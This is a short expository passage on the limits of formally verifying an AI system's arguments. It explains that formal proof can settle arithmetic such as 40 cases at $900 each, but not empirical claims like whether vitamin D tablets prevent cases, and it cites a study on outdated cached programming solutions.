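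The formal statement may also fail to express what its author meant. A program could prove that software meets its written specification even though the specification leaves out an important danger. If a definition changes, somebody has to run the check again. *Many Steps into One* tested stored solutions to programming tasks, where a program could check each answer exactly. Systems that trusted a solution because of its past successes gave 35 to 73 times as many outdated answers as the paper's recommended method.

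Translating an AI system's argument into formal language would therefore make only some of the verdicts on it safe to reuse. Software can prove that 40 cases at $900 each cost $36,000, but a judge would still have to decide whether the tablets would prevent 40 cases in homes where most residents already take vitamin D.
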